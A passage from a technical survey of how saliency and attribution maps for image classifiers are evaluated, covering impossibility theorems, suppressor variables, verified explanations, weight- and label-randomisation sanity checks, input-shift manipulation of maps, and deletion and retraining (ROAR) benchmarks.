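The proof uses a network that depends on only one input. Linearity lets us treat that input in isolation, and by completeness its score equals the output at the image minus the average output at the baseline. We can then change the function far from the image, where the baseline lies, until the score equals any chosen number, while leaving the function near the image unchanged. Two networks with opposite behaviour near the image can therefore receive the same score.

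This does not apply to every attribution method. RISE is not complete, since its scores of $(1, 1)$ in the toy example above add up to 2, while the output rose by only 1. The plain gradient is not complete either. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always correctly shows whether a small enough change to an input would affect the output, but "small enough" may be far smaller than any change a user cares about.

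The theorem concerns the worst case, and the networks people train may be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two replies to this objection. The first is a study of a simple family of functions, $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random from a normal distribution. For certain baselines, any complete and linear attribution differs in sign from the slope 25% to 50% of the time, so the failures do not depend on one contrived function.

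The second reply is an experiment on eight standard datasets, three of which contain small images. The team trained ten networks on each dataset and picked 20 test examples. For the images, they sampled ten pixels, varied each one by up to 10% of its range in both directions and recorded how the output changed. They then checked whether the attribution predicted the direction of the change, and whether it identified pixels to which the output was unusually sensitive. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing on almost everything. Three local methods, the gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), sometimes did much better on tabular data. No method clearly beat guessing on images.

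The image results are less damaging than they look, because each test concerned a single pixel, whereas a person reading a heat map looks at regions of hundreds or thousands of pixels. A map could be useless for ranking single pixels and still highlight the right corner of an X-ray. The theorem also applies to groups of inputs, so no proof guarantees that reading a map by region is reliable. Experiments on regions are needed to test whether it is reliable for ordinary networks.

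*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. (Completeness here is a property of the ranking and doesn't involve sums.) The argument starts from the fact that equally good models can rely on different members of a correlated group. Lean, a proof-checking program, has verified the proof. This rules out errors of logic, but the assumptions may still not fit a given image classifier, and the detailed results concern other kinds of model, such as decision-tree ensembles. However, neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so it is reasonable to expect the same problem in images.

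### Different maps for the same classifier

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM usually explain a class's raw score $S_c$, also known as its logit, and not its probability. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the logits are not unique. Add the same function $g(I)$ of the image to the logit of every class. The softmax then gives

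$$\frac{\exp(S_c + g)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(S_{c'} + g)} = \frac{e^{g}\exp S_c}{e^{g}\sum_{c'} \exp S_{c'}} = P_c$$

The factor $e^g$ cancels, so every probability stays the same for every image. The gradient of the logit does not:

$$\frac{\partial (S_c + g)}{\partial I} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I} + \frac{\partial g}{\partial I}$$

For example, take two classes with logits $S_1 = x_1$ and $S_2 = 0$, and add $5x_2$ to both. The gradient for the first class goes from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 5)$. The second map gives most of its weight to $x_2$, an input that has no effect on any probability in either version. Integrated Gradients has the same problem when it is applied to the logit, because $x_2$ does contribute to the logit. Its scores are complete and satisfy both parts of the sensitivity axiom, but they describe a quantity that is a poor guide to the classifier's decisions.

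Explaining the logarithm of the probability avoids this. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \log P_c}{\partial I} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I} - \sum_{c'} P_{c'} \frac{\partial S_{c'}}{\partial I}$$

and since the probabilities add up to one, $\partial g/\partial I$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The difference between two logits is safe for the same reason. But this fix has a cost. When the classifier is very confident, the gradient of the log-probability is close to zero, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise from training can then dominate it.

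Standard training depends only on the probabilities, so it does not constrain $g$. Gradient maps could therefore look like anything in principle, but those of ordinary networks tend to highlight objects. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also encode a rough model of what images of each class look like, and that gradient maps reflect this model more than the classifier's decisions.

To test the idea, they trained four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first was trained normally. The second had an extra training term that pushed its logits towards a better model of the images, the third had a term that pushed them away from one, and the fourth had a penalty on large gradients. They then replaced the pixels that each gradient map ranked lowest and measured how much accuracy each network kept. The second and fourth versions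 kept the most and the third kept the least, as the idea predicts.

A follow-up used the maps from all four networks to choose pixels for the ordinary network. Maps from the second and fourth networks did better than the ordinary network's own maps. A map can therefore do well on such a test by tracking what is typical of the images, without depending on the network it is meant to explain. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers, but acknowledge that they cannot explain why ordinary training should produce a good model of the images.

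Saliency maps can also depend on how software encodes an image. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) found that some methods give different maps for equivalent networks that take pixel values in different ranges.

### Inputs that matter but do not predict the label

Even a map that correctly reports what affects the output can mislead. Suppose that a classifier receives two numbers from an X-ray. The first is the brightness of a patch of lung, which depends on disease but also on the exposure of the film. The second is the brightness of an empty corner, which depends only on the exposure:

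$$x_1 = \text{signal} + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = \text{noise}, \qquad f = x_1 - x_2 = \text{signal}$$

The signal is $+1$ for disease and $-1$ for health. The best classifier subtracts the corner from the lung patch and is always right. For a patient with disease and an exposure of 3, the input is $(4, 3)$ and the output is 1. The gradient is $(1, -1)$, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives $(4, -3)$. Both maps mark the corner about as strongly as the lung patch, although the corner alone contains no information about the disease. Statisticians call an input like $x_2$ a suppressor variable. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same pair of equations.

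*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) worked out the scores for a slightly more general case, in which the noise in the two inputs is correlated but not identical. The gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients and SHAP all gave the suppressor a non-zero score. Looking only at the highest scores would not help, since the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative input. A few methods gave the suppressor zero, including Pattern, which scores each input by its covariance with the output across the data. In the X-ray example, the corner gets zero because exposure does not vary with disease.

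Whether this is a fault of the method depends on what the reader concludes from the map. The network's output does depend on the corner's pixel values in the image file, since setting them to zero changes the output from 1 to 4. But the corner does not predict disease, and a different exposure would not have changed the output, because the exposure affects both numbers and cancels out. The map is therefore faithful, and the mistake is to infer that the corner is evidence for the label because the network uses it.

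Haufe and colleagues put more of the blame on the methods. They argue that the purposes people want attributions for, such as finding confounded data or checking for bias, all require a non-zero score to mean that the input is statistically associated with the label. They call this the statistical association property and show that most popular methods lack it. They note that deletion experiments can't detect the problem, because removing a suppressor makes the classifier worse.

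This criticism is right for shortcut audits. *Feature salience* (2026) describes a network that subtracts a watermark from the pixels underneath it. A map may highlight the watermark even though the network has not learned a shortcut, and retraining the network to ignore the watermark could lower its accuracy for no benefit. A highlighted watermark is a reason to test the network on images that never had one. If accuracy does not drop, the network was probably only removing the watermark.

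But a safety engineer may need to know about a suppressor. Suppose the noise in the X-ray example follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, and a broken sensor turns the corner black. The classifier's output becomes signal plus noise, and its accuracy falls from 100% to about 63%. A score of zero for the corner would have hidden this weakness.

Requiring an association with the label also rules out inputs that predict the label only in combination. Suppose a label depends on whether two patches have the same colour, and all colour combinations are equally common. Neither patch alone predicts the label, so a method with the statistical association property would have to give both a score of zero, even though together they determine the label. *cc-Shapley* (2026) makes this objection to measures that consider one input at a time. A shortcut could be a combination like the two patches.

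The dispute over Shapley values is about a similar choice. Sarpong and Commey explain that one version, the interventional, sets an input to its baseline value regardless of the other inputs, which suits debugging. The conditional version respects the correlations in the data and suits questions about what predicts the label. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application. However, Wilming and colleagues show that the conditional version still gives credit to suppressors. In the example, it does so because knowing the corner makes the reading from the lung more precise.

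Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their model is linear, has only two inputs, and uses a suppressor that is perfectly independent of the label, which is rare in real data. Their example still refutes the general claim that a highlighted region must be evidence for the label.

### Asking narrower questions

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest starting from a precisely stated question and querying the network directly. Suppose the question is whether an input affects the output at all within a range of width $\delta$. The tester tries $n$ random values in that range and raises an alarm if the output ever moves by more than a chosen amount $\varepsilon$. This never produces a false alarm, since an alarm requires an actual change. If the output can't change faster than $L$ per unit of input, the guaranteed chance of catching a change larger than $\varepsilon$ is

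$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

With $L = \delta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ten queries give 89% and twenty give 99%.

The number of network runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would catch more than 90% of cases in which a 5% change to the pixels moves the output by more than 1%. A real watermark may have hundreds of pixels, and the speed limit $L$ is often unknown or too large to help. Checking whether one particular edit, such as painting over the watermark, changes the output takes only one extra run per image.

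Such queries can only check a cue that somebody already suspects, so a map that suggests good suspects would still be useful.

### Explanations with a proof attached

A formally verified explanation provides a set of pixels and a guarantee instead of scores. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) looks for a set $A$ such that, if the pixels in $A$ stay fixed, changing each of the other pixels by up to $\varepsilon$ cannot alter the label. The set must also be minimal, meaning that if any pixel in $A$ could also change by up to $\varepsilon$, some combination of changes would alter the label.

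VeriX builds the set by checking the pixels one by one. In an example with nine pixels, it first uses a verification program to prove that varying pixel 1 can never change the label, so pixel 1 is free to vary from then on. The same check frees pixels 2 and 3. When pixel 4 varies along with these three, the verifier finds a combination of changes that alters the label, so pixel 4 goes into the explanation. The procedure ends with pixels 4, 5 and 8 in the explanation. For each of these, the user also gets an altered image that shows how the label could change.

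The explanations can differ from what people expect. For a handwritten "2", the explanation included some black background pixels as well as parts of the white stroke, because whitening the right background pixels could turn the digit into a "0" or a "3".

The guarantee covers only changes up to size $\varepsilon$, so a proof about slight changes in brightness does not cover the removal of a lesion or a change of hospital. If no change of size $\varepsilon$ to the whole image can alter the label, the explanation is empty, so a very robust network may get no explanation until the user chooses a larger $\varepsilon$. The explanation also depends on the order in which VeriX processes the pixels. The final set contains no unnecessary pixels, but a different set may be smaller, and finding the smallest usually takes too much computation.

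Speed is the main practical obstacle. A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels to check, and with ten possible labels each check can require nine proofs. In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) reduced the time by 90% on digits, partly by checking pixels in batches. Checking pixels in a better order helped shrink the explanations by 38% on traffic signs. Another search procedure finds smaller explanations but takes longer. Explanation size also helped detect wrong predictions and unfamiliar images, so it might serve as a run-time warning if it could be computed fast enough.

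Pixel-level certificates give a different guarantee, about the stability of the map. People can deliberately distort saliency maps while leaving the network's predictions unchanged, so stability is worth having. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to 100 copies of an image and compute a map for each. In every map they mark the top $K$ per cent of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant. A pixel gets a certificate if it falls on the same side in more than a set share $\tau$ of noisy copies, and otherwise the method abstains. For noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the certified result then holds for any change to the image whose total size, measured as the square root of the sum of squares, stays below

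$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. With their usual settings of $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, $R$ is 0.10, and the statistical confidence is 99.9%.

That radius is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it allows one colour value of one pixel to change by about 25 of the usual 255 steps, or all 150,528 values of a standard colour image to change equally by less than a tenth of a step each. The certificate also covers only the smoothed map of important and unimportant pixels, not the original heat map.

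Anani and colleagues compared 12 attribution methods on five classifiers, using 100 photographs. In maps computed at the pixel level, RISE had the largest share of certified pixels, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. The other methods that work backwards through the network, including Integrated Gradients, had almost no certified pixels. Certifying against larger changes lowered the share for most methods.

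Stability and accuracy often did not go together. To measure accuracy, the team arranged four photographs of different classes in a grid and checked whether the certified pixels for a class fell in the right photograph. At the network's last layer, many pixels in plain gradient maps were certified because the maps showed nearly the same grid-like pattern for every image, but they located the right photograph no better than chance. RISE and LRP best balanced the two. But certifying a RISE map for a single image would take 800,000 runs of the network, using 100 noisy copies and, for each copy, the 8,000 masks that Petsiuk and colleagues used for ResNet-50.

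## Tests that randomise the network or shift its input

Few attribution methods come with a proof that establishes much about an ordinary network. A randomisation test is an easy way to check whether the maps at least depend on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the two standard versions, one of which scrambles the weights and the other the training labels. Some popular methods did badly on both.

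### Scrambling the weights

The weight test starts with a map from the trained network. The experimenter replaces the weights of the last layer, which produces the class scores, with random numbers and computes the map for the same image again. They then randomise the layer before it as well, and continue back to the layer that receives the pixels, until no learned weights remain. They compare the map from each step with the original. A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained.

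Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, which they scrambled in 17 steps. They also tested smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

They measured similarity in four ways. Two were rank correlations, which compare how two maps order the pixels and are near zero for unrelated maps. One kept the signs of the scores, while the other used absolute values and so treated evidence for and against a class alike. The third measure was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and the fourth compared the directions of their edges. Gradient maps of 50 photographs scored close to zero on all four measures when compared with random noise, as they should.

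Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed as more of the network's layers were randomised. Guided Backpropagation's crisp, attractive maps stayed the same however many layers were random. This method works backwards through the network like the plain gradient, but it discards negative gradients at every ReLU, the step that turns negative numbers into zero. For a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of the skeleton, the Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a copy with completely random weights.

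Guided Grad-CAM, which gets its fine detail from Guided Backpropagation, also failed. This casts some doubt on the early experiment in which online workers used Guided Grad-CAM maps to judge which of two networks was more reliable. The two networks had different architectures, so the workers may have been responding to the difference in architecture rather than to what the networks had learned.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result, as did gradient × input, a simpler method that multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomised, and the absolute-value correlation reflected this. But the signs of the scores no longer matched, and the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the pixel values. If the background pixels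 around a digit are zero, multiplying the image by any numbers, even random ones, gives a picture of the digit.

### Scrambling the labels

In the label test, experimenters shuffle the training labels, so that a picture of a 0 may carry the label 7, and train a new network of the same design. Adebayo and colleagues trained theirs to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled data. A network can do this only by memorising the examples, and on new images it does no better than chance. A method that explains why a digit is a 0 should therefore give different maps for this network and one trained on the true labels.

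Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. In Integrated Gradients and gradient × input maps, many signs changed but the digit stayed clearly visible. An analyst who saw only these maps could easily have mistaken them for sensible explanations, even though the network could not recognise digits.

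### Maps that resemble edge drawings

Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the maps that changed least looked strikingly like the output of a classical edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network or training data.

They traced the resemblance in a very small network, which slides one filter $w$ of 3 by 3 weights over a grey image, sets negative responses to zero, and adds up the rest. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the filter's response is positive and 0 where it is negative. Away from the border, the gradient of the output $l$ at a pixel is then

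$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

In an evenly coloured region, the filter responds the same way everywhere, so all the pixels get the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern of ones and zeros changes, and so does the gradient. Edges can therefore show up in the map even if the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but they do not prove it.

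The resemblance is dangerous because someone who already believes that a classifier recognises birds by their shape will take an outline of the bird as confirmation.

### Why a failure matters for debugging

If a map stays the same after somebody erases everything a network has learned, it contains no information about that learning, so an engineer cannot use it to debug mistakes in what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues argue more generally that every attribution method is insensitive to some changes to the network or the data, and that users should reject a method that is insensitive to a change that matters for their task. They allow that a map that stays the same after the learning is erased might still reflect the network's architecture, which also shapes the network's output.

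### Shifting the input

A map can also have the opposite fault and change when nothing about the network's behaviour has changed. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* presents a test for this, called input invariance. It compares two networks that are equivalent by construction. The second receives the same images with a fixed amount $m$ added, and its first layer cancels the addition. If a neuron in the first network computes $w^T x + b$, its counterpart has the constant $b' = b - w^T m$, so that

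$$w^T(x + m) + b' = w^T x + b$$

All later layers receive the same numbers, so the two networks give the same output for corresponding images.

A neuron with one input, a weight of 2 and no constant outputs 1 for a pixel value of 0.5. Subtracting 1 from every pixel changes that value to −0.5, and setting the constant to 2 keeps the output at −1 + 2 = 1. The gradient is 2 in both cases, but gradient × input changes from 1 to −1.

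The experiment used a digit classifier with 98.3% accuracy and shifted the pixel range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0]. Gradient and Guided Backpropagation maps stayed identical, while gradient × input and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) maps changed. Integrated Gradients maps changed with a baseline of zeros but not with a black baseline. SmoothGrad passed or failed depending on whether the method it averaged passed.

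The team then chose the shift to make a map show whatever they wanted. To make gradient × input produce a target map $\hat{s}$ for one image, it is enough to solve for the shift:

$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{\partial f/\partial x} - x$$

They used a hand-drawn cat as the target and limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. The maps for a digit then showed a cat under gradient × input, LRP, and Integrated Gradients with either baseline. A forged highlight over a lung would be much harder to detect than a cat.

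With Integrated Gradients, the user can easily avoid this problem by adding the same shift to the baseline. The difference between image and baseline then stays the same, as do the gradients along the path, so the map does not change. The baseline of zeros failed because zero means black in one range and white in the other. Subtracting the average photograph from every image also changes what zero means, so a developer who then uses a baseline of zeros is comparing each image with the average photograph, perhaps without realising it.

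Passing this test does not prove that a method shows what the network learned. Guided Backpropagation passed. An edge detector would also pass when the shift is uniform, because adding the same number to every pixel leaves the differences between neighbouring pixels unchanged.

### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail the weight test because of the images used. Each MNIST image contains only a digit. A map of a trained network should mark that digit, and an untrained network may respond to the same strokes, so the two maps can look alike even if the method depends on the network. ImageNet photographs often show a single centred object and may have a similar effect.

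They therefore invented tasks for which trained and untrained networks should produce different maps. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whether anything was missing. Even on intact digits, Guided Backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained network and an untrained one. In another, images contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, and each network's maps marked the object it had learned to name. The last task paired small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation marked the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one.

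Yona and Greenfeld support this with example maps, not similarity scores, but the examples are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation always ignores what a network has learned. They also complicate the rule about debugging, because a method that fails the weight test might still reveal some faults. On ordinary digits, a Guided Backpropagation map that marks the digit means little, since an untrained network produces much the same map. A map that singled out a shape in the corner would be more informative. A normal-looking map from a method that fails the test is still no reason to think that the network is sound.

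Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, likewise takes a method's failure on the test to apply only to the network and task used. Developers who want to rely on the test should run it on their own network and images.

### What survives the scrambling

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, noticed that the methods ranked in nearly opposite order on two kinds of test. Guided Backpropagation and LRP did badly when the network's weights were randomised, but clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients in a deletion test that blurred the highlighted patches. The researchers offer two explanations for this.

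One is that the weight test rewards noise. SSIM multiplies a term for the average brightness of two patches by the term

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the term is tiny. A method that returned pure noise would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Gradient maps of deep networks resemble noise, so their good results may be partly due to it.

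The other explanation is that scrambling from the top leaves much of the network in place. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, random layers above them cannot respond to it either, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after the scrambling. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Binder and colleagues prove that when one group of signals is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, random weights give the weaker group the larger positive total at most about 3% of the time. Some networks, such as ResNet-34, also have skip connections, which copy signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled single layers of ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones. The network had changed only in part, so a map that changed completely would have been inaccurate.

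They also cite a reply in which Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, co-inventors of Integrated Gradients, showed that the method passes the weight test if the comparison keeps the signs. This is a fair defence for people who look at signed maps, but not for those whose software displays only absolute values.

Several members of Binder's team had helped to invent LRP, which does badly in the weight test, but their arguments can be judged on their merits. The argument about surviving layers applies only to networks that are partly random, so it does not cover the 2018 finding that Guided Backpropagation maps looked the same even when every layer was random. Binder and colleagues accept that a map should respond to changes in the weights. They recommend using the test only to check whether scrambling the weights changes the map at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

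### Attempts to repair the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two fixes. The first reduces the advantage of noisy methods by averaging each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image before the comparison. Gradient-based methods then did worse, while Guided Backpropagation's results hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on a small ResNet.

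The second repair scrambles the whole network at once and measures how much more disordered the map becomes. It sorts the scores of a map into bins and computes the entropy $\xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of scores in bin $i$. With $e$ for the original map and $\hat{e}$ for the map from the random network, the result is

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

An edge drawing scores zero because randomising the network does not change it. Pure noise also scores about zero because it is equally disordered before and after, so a method can no longer pass by using the weights to seed a random pattern.

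In this version of the test, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient, the reverse of the 2018 result. Random maps scored lower than in the original test, but LRP, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad still ranked slightly below random maps in some settings. No method was best across all the networks and datasets.

Hedström and colleagues also checked whether each test's scores and rankings stayed stable under minor disturbances and changed under severe ones, and combined the results into a reliability score with a maximum of 1. Averaged over their 16 settings, the original test scored 0.61, the version with averaging 0.62 and the entropy version 0.65. These improvements are small, and all three versions are still too unreliable to be a good basis for choosing between saliency methods.

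The maps from every method they tested changed at least somewhat when the weights were random, so every method passed in the weak sense that Binder and colleagues recommend. Guided Backpropagation had failed the test in 2018. Part of the disagreement is over how much a map must change to pass, since there is no agreed threshold.

### How researchers use the tests now

Researchers still run the weight test on new methods but draw different conclusions from it. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the test's known shortcomings and uses it only as a "complementary diagnostic tool". It scrambles only the last three layers of VGG-16, so the network keeps most of what it learned about images.

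*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) includes checks that scramble either the network's weights or the image's pixels. It reports that on vision transformers, which are newer networks that process an image as a sequence of patches, most methods showed low sensitivity to this scrambling and Grad-CAM showed almost none. The fact that Grad-CAM passed on Inception v3 in 2018 is therefore weak evidence about its maps for a transformer.

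*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) draws a stronger conclusion from passing the weight randomisation test. Its new classifier's maps changed when the weights were randomised, which the paper takes to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The result does not support that conclusion, since a map can depend on every weight and still highlight the wrong pixels. Sarpong and Commey accordingly treat both of the 2018 tests as necessary but not sufficient.

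## Experiments that delete the highlighted pixels

A deletion test checks more directly than a randomisation test whether a map marks the pixels the network relied on. If it does, the network's score should fall when someone removes those pixels. Nobody has to judge where the map should point, so a map that marks the snow behind a wolf can look wrong and still do well if the network relied on the snow.

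### From a ranking to a single number

In a deletion test, the experimenter ranks an image's pixels by their scores in the map and blacks them out a few per cent at a time, highest first. After each step they run the network again and record the class score, until the whole image is gone. An insertion test does the reverse, starting from an empty or heavily blurred image. If the map is faithful, the score should fall early in the deletion test and rise early in the insertion test. Petsiuk and colleagues popularised both tests in the paper that introduced RISE. For an object detector, the experimenter tracks one chosen box instead of a class score.

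The usual summary is the area under the curve of scores. If the experimenter works in $K$ equal steps and records the scores $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_K$, the area is

$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{s_{k-1}+s_k}{2}$$

A low area is good in a deletion test and a high one is good in an insertion test.

The X-ray classifier from the earlier example gives the full score of 1 if it sees either a lesion or a hospital tag. Here the image has three equal parts: the lesion, the tag and an empty corner. Map A ranks the tag second, while map B fails to highlight it and ranks it last.

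| Map | Ranking | Scores in deletion | Deletion area | Scores in insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | lesion, tag, corner | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 |
| B | lesion, corner, tag | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 |

The insertion test gives both maps the same result, because the lesion alone restores the full score. The deletion test gives them different results, because the score stays high until the tag is deleted too. Someone looking for shortcuts should therefore not rely on an insertion test alone.

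### Damaged images and retraining

Blacking out pixels removes information, but it also makes the image unlike the intact photographs the network was trained on. The network has not learned to treat a black patch as missing information. If the score falls, either change could be the cause.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. Networks they trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to name the object, and most of the original drop occurred because the first network had not been trained on damaged photographs.

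Their remedy was ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The experimenter computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains new networks on the modified images. A map scores better when the new networks are less accurate. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of attribution methods on three collections of photographs, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels. They also ran a companion test that kept the top-ranked pixels and removed the others. The two tests required 540 modified datasets, with five networks trained on each.

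Three popular methods, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad did not improve them. Squaring the scores, which moves large negative ones from the bottom of the ranking to the top, lifted the three methods slightly above random. Only SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, clearly beat both the random ranking and the edge detector.

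Retraining removes one confound but changes what the test measures. Suppose an X-ray classifier relies entirely on hospital tags, and a faithful map marks only the tag. A new network trained without the tags will learn to use the lesions and stay accurate, so ROAR gives the faithful map a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one the maps explain, and that accuracy may not drop until every redundant cue is gone. They argue that when accuracy does drop, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too.

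The same shift appears in the artificial data they used to check ROAR. Each example has 16 inputs, and only the first four carry information about the label:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } z > 0$$

The vector $a$ is zero after its fourth entry, $\eta$ is noise that all the inputs share, and $\epsilon$ is separate noise for each input. Hooker and colleagues removed the twelve uninformative inputs first, an order they call the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held steady until all twelve were gone. They count this as a success for ROAR.

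But the original model, a least-squares fit, did use those twelve inputs. Its weights are proportional to

$$a - \frac{a\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert^2 + 0.01}\, d$$

which is generally not zero for an uninformative input. The model uses these inputs to subtract the shared noise, as the classifier in the suppressor example used the empty corner of the X-ray. The fall in accuracy without retraining reflected a real dependence. A retrained model can do the subtraction with the four inputs that remain. ROAR therefore measures which pixels hold information that some network could use, whereas an auditor wants to know what this network uses.

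### How consistent the scores are

A test of attribution methods should also rank them consistently, and Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, found that deletion tests may not. They compared four methods and an edge detector on all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their main measure was the area over the perturbation curve, the average drop in the classifier's output over $L$ removal steps:

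$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=1}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ steps, and the angle brackets denote the average over all images. A high value is good when the top-ranked pixels are deleted first.

Every image gives its own ranking of the methods. To see whether these rankings agreed, Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic from psychological testing:

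$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance, so alpha is 1 if all the images give the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest alpha for any version of the test was 0.48, with the edge detector included. The edge detector ranked low on most images, and without it the highest alpha was 0.37.

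When agreement is low, a method's good average score is weak evidence that its next map will be good. This matters to a radiologist, who has to make a decision about one patient with that patient's map on the screen. The measurements may still be correct, because one method may work better on some images than on others.

The replacement value also changed which method did best. Gradient × input came first when Tomsett and colleagues filled the removed pixels with the average colour, and SHAP came first when they used random colours. The order of the methods reversed when they removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, a test in which a good map should keep the network's score high for longer. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes relevance backwards through the network as LRP does, then did best, and gradient × input did worst. Both of the top methods rank flat patches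 of colour lowest, and painting a flat patch with the average colour removes little information. Tomsett and colleagues used only one small network and present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong.

### The shape of the hole

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) traced part of the inconsistency to the shape of the removed region. For example, a network might be trained to classify whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, and blacking out those pixels leaves a hole on the same side. A retrained network can use the hole's position to classify the image correctly, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

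They described this with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that records which pixels are gone, and $x'$ the image after filling the gaps. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C\mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C\mid x')$$

The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The test should measure only the first term on the right, which is the information in the surviving pixel values. The second term is what the mask's shape reveals about the class. The last term cancels the second term if the mask is hard to reconstruct from the filled image. If the removed pixels all have a reserved colour, the mask can be read directly from the image, so the last term is zero.

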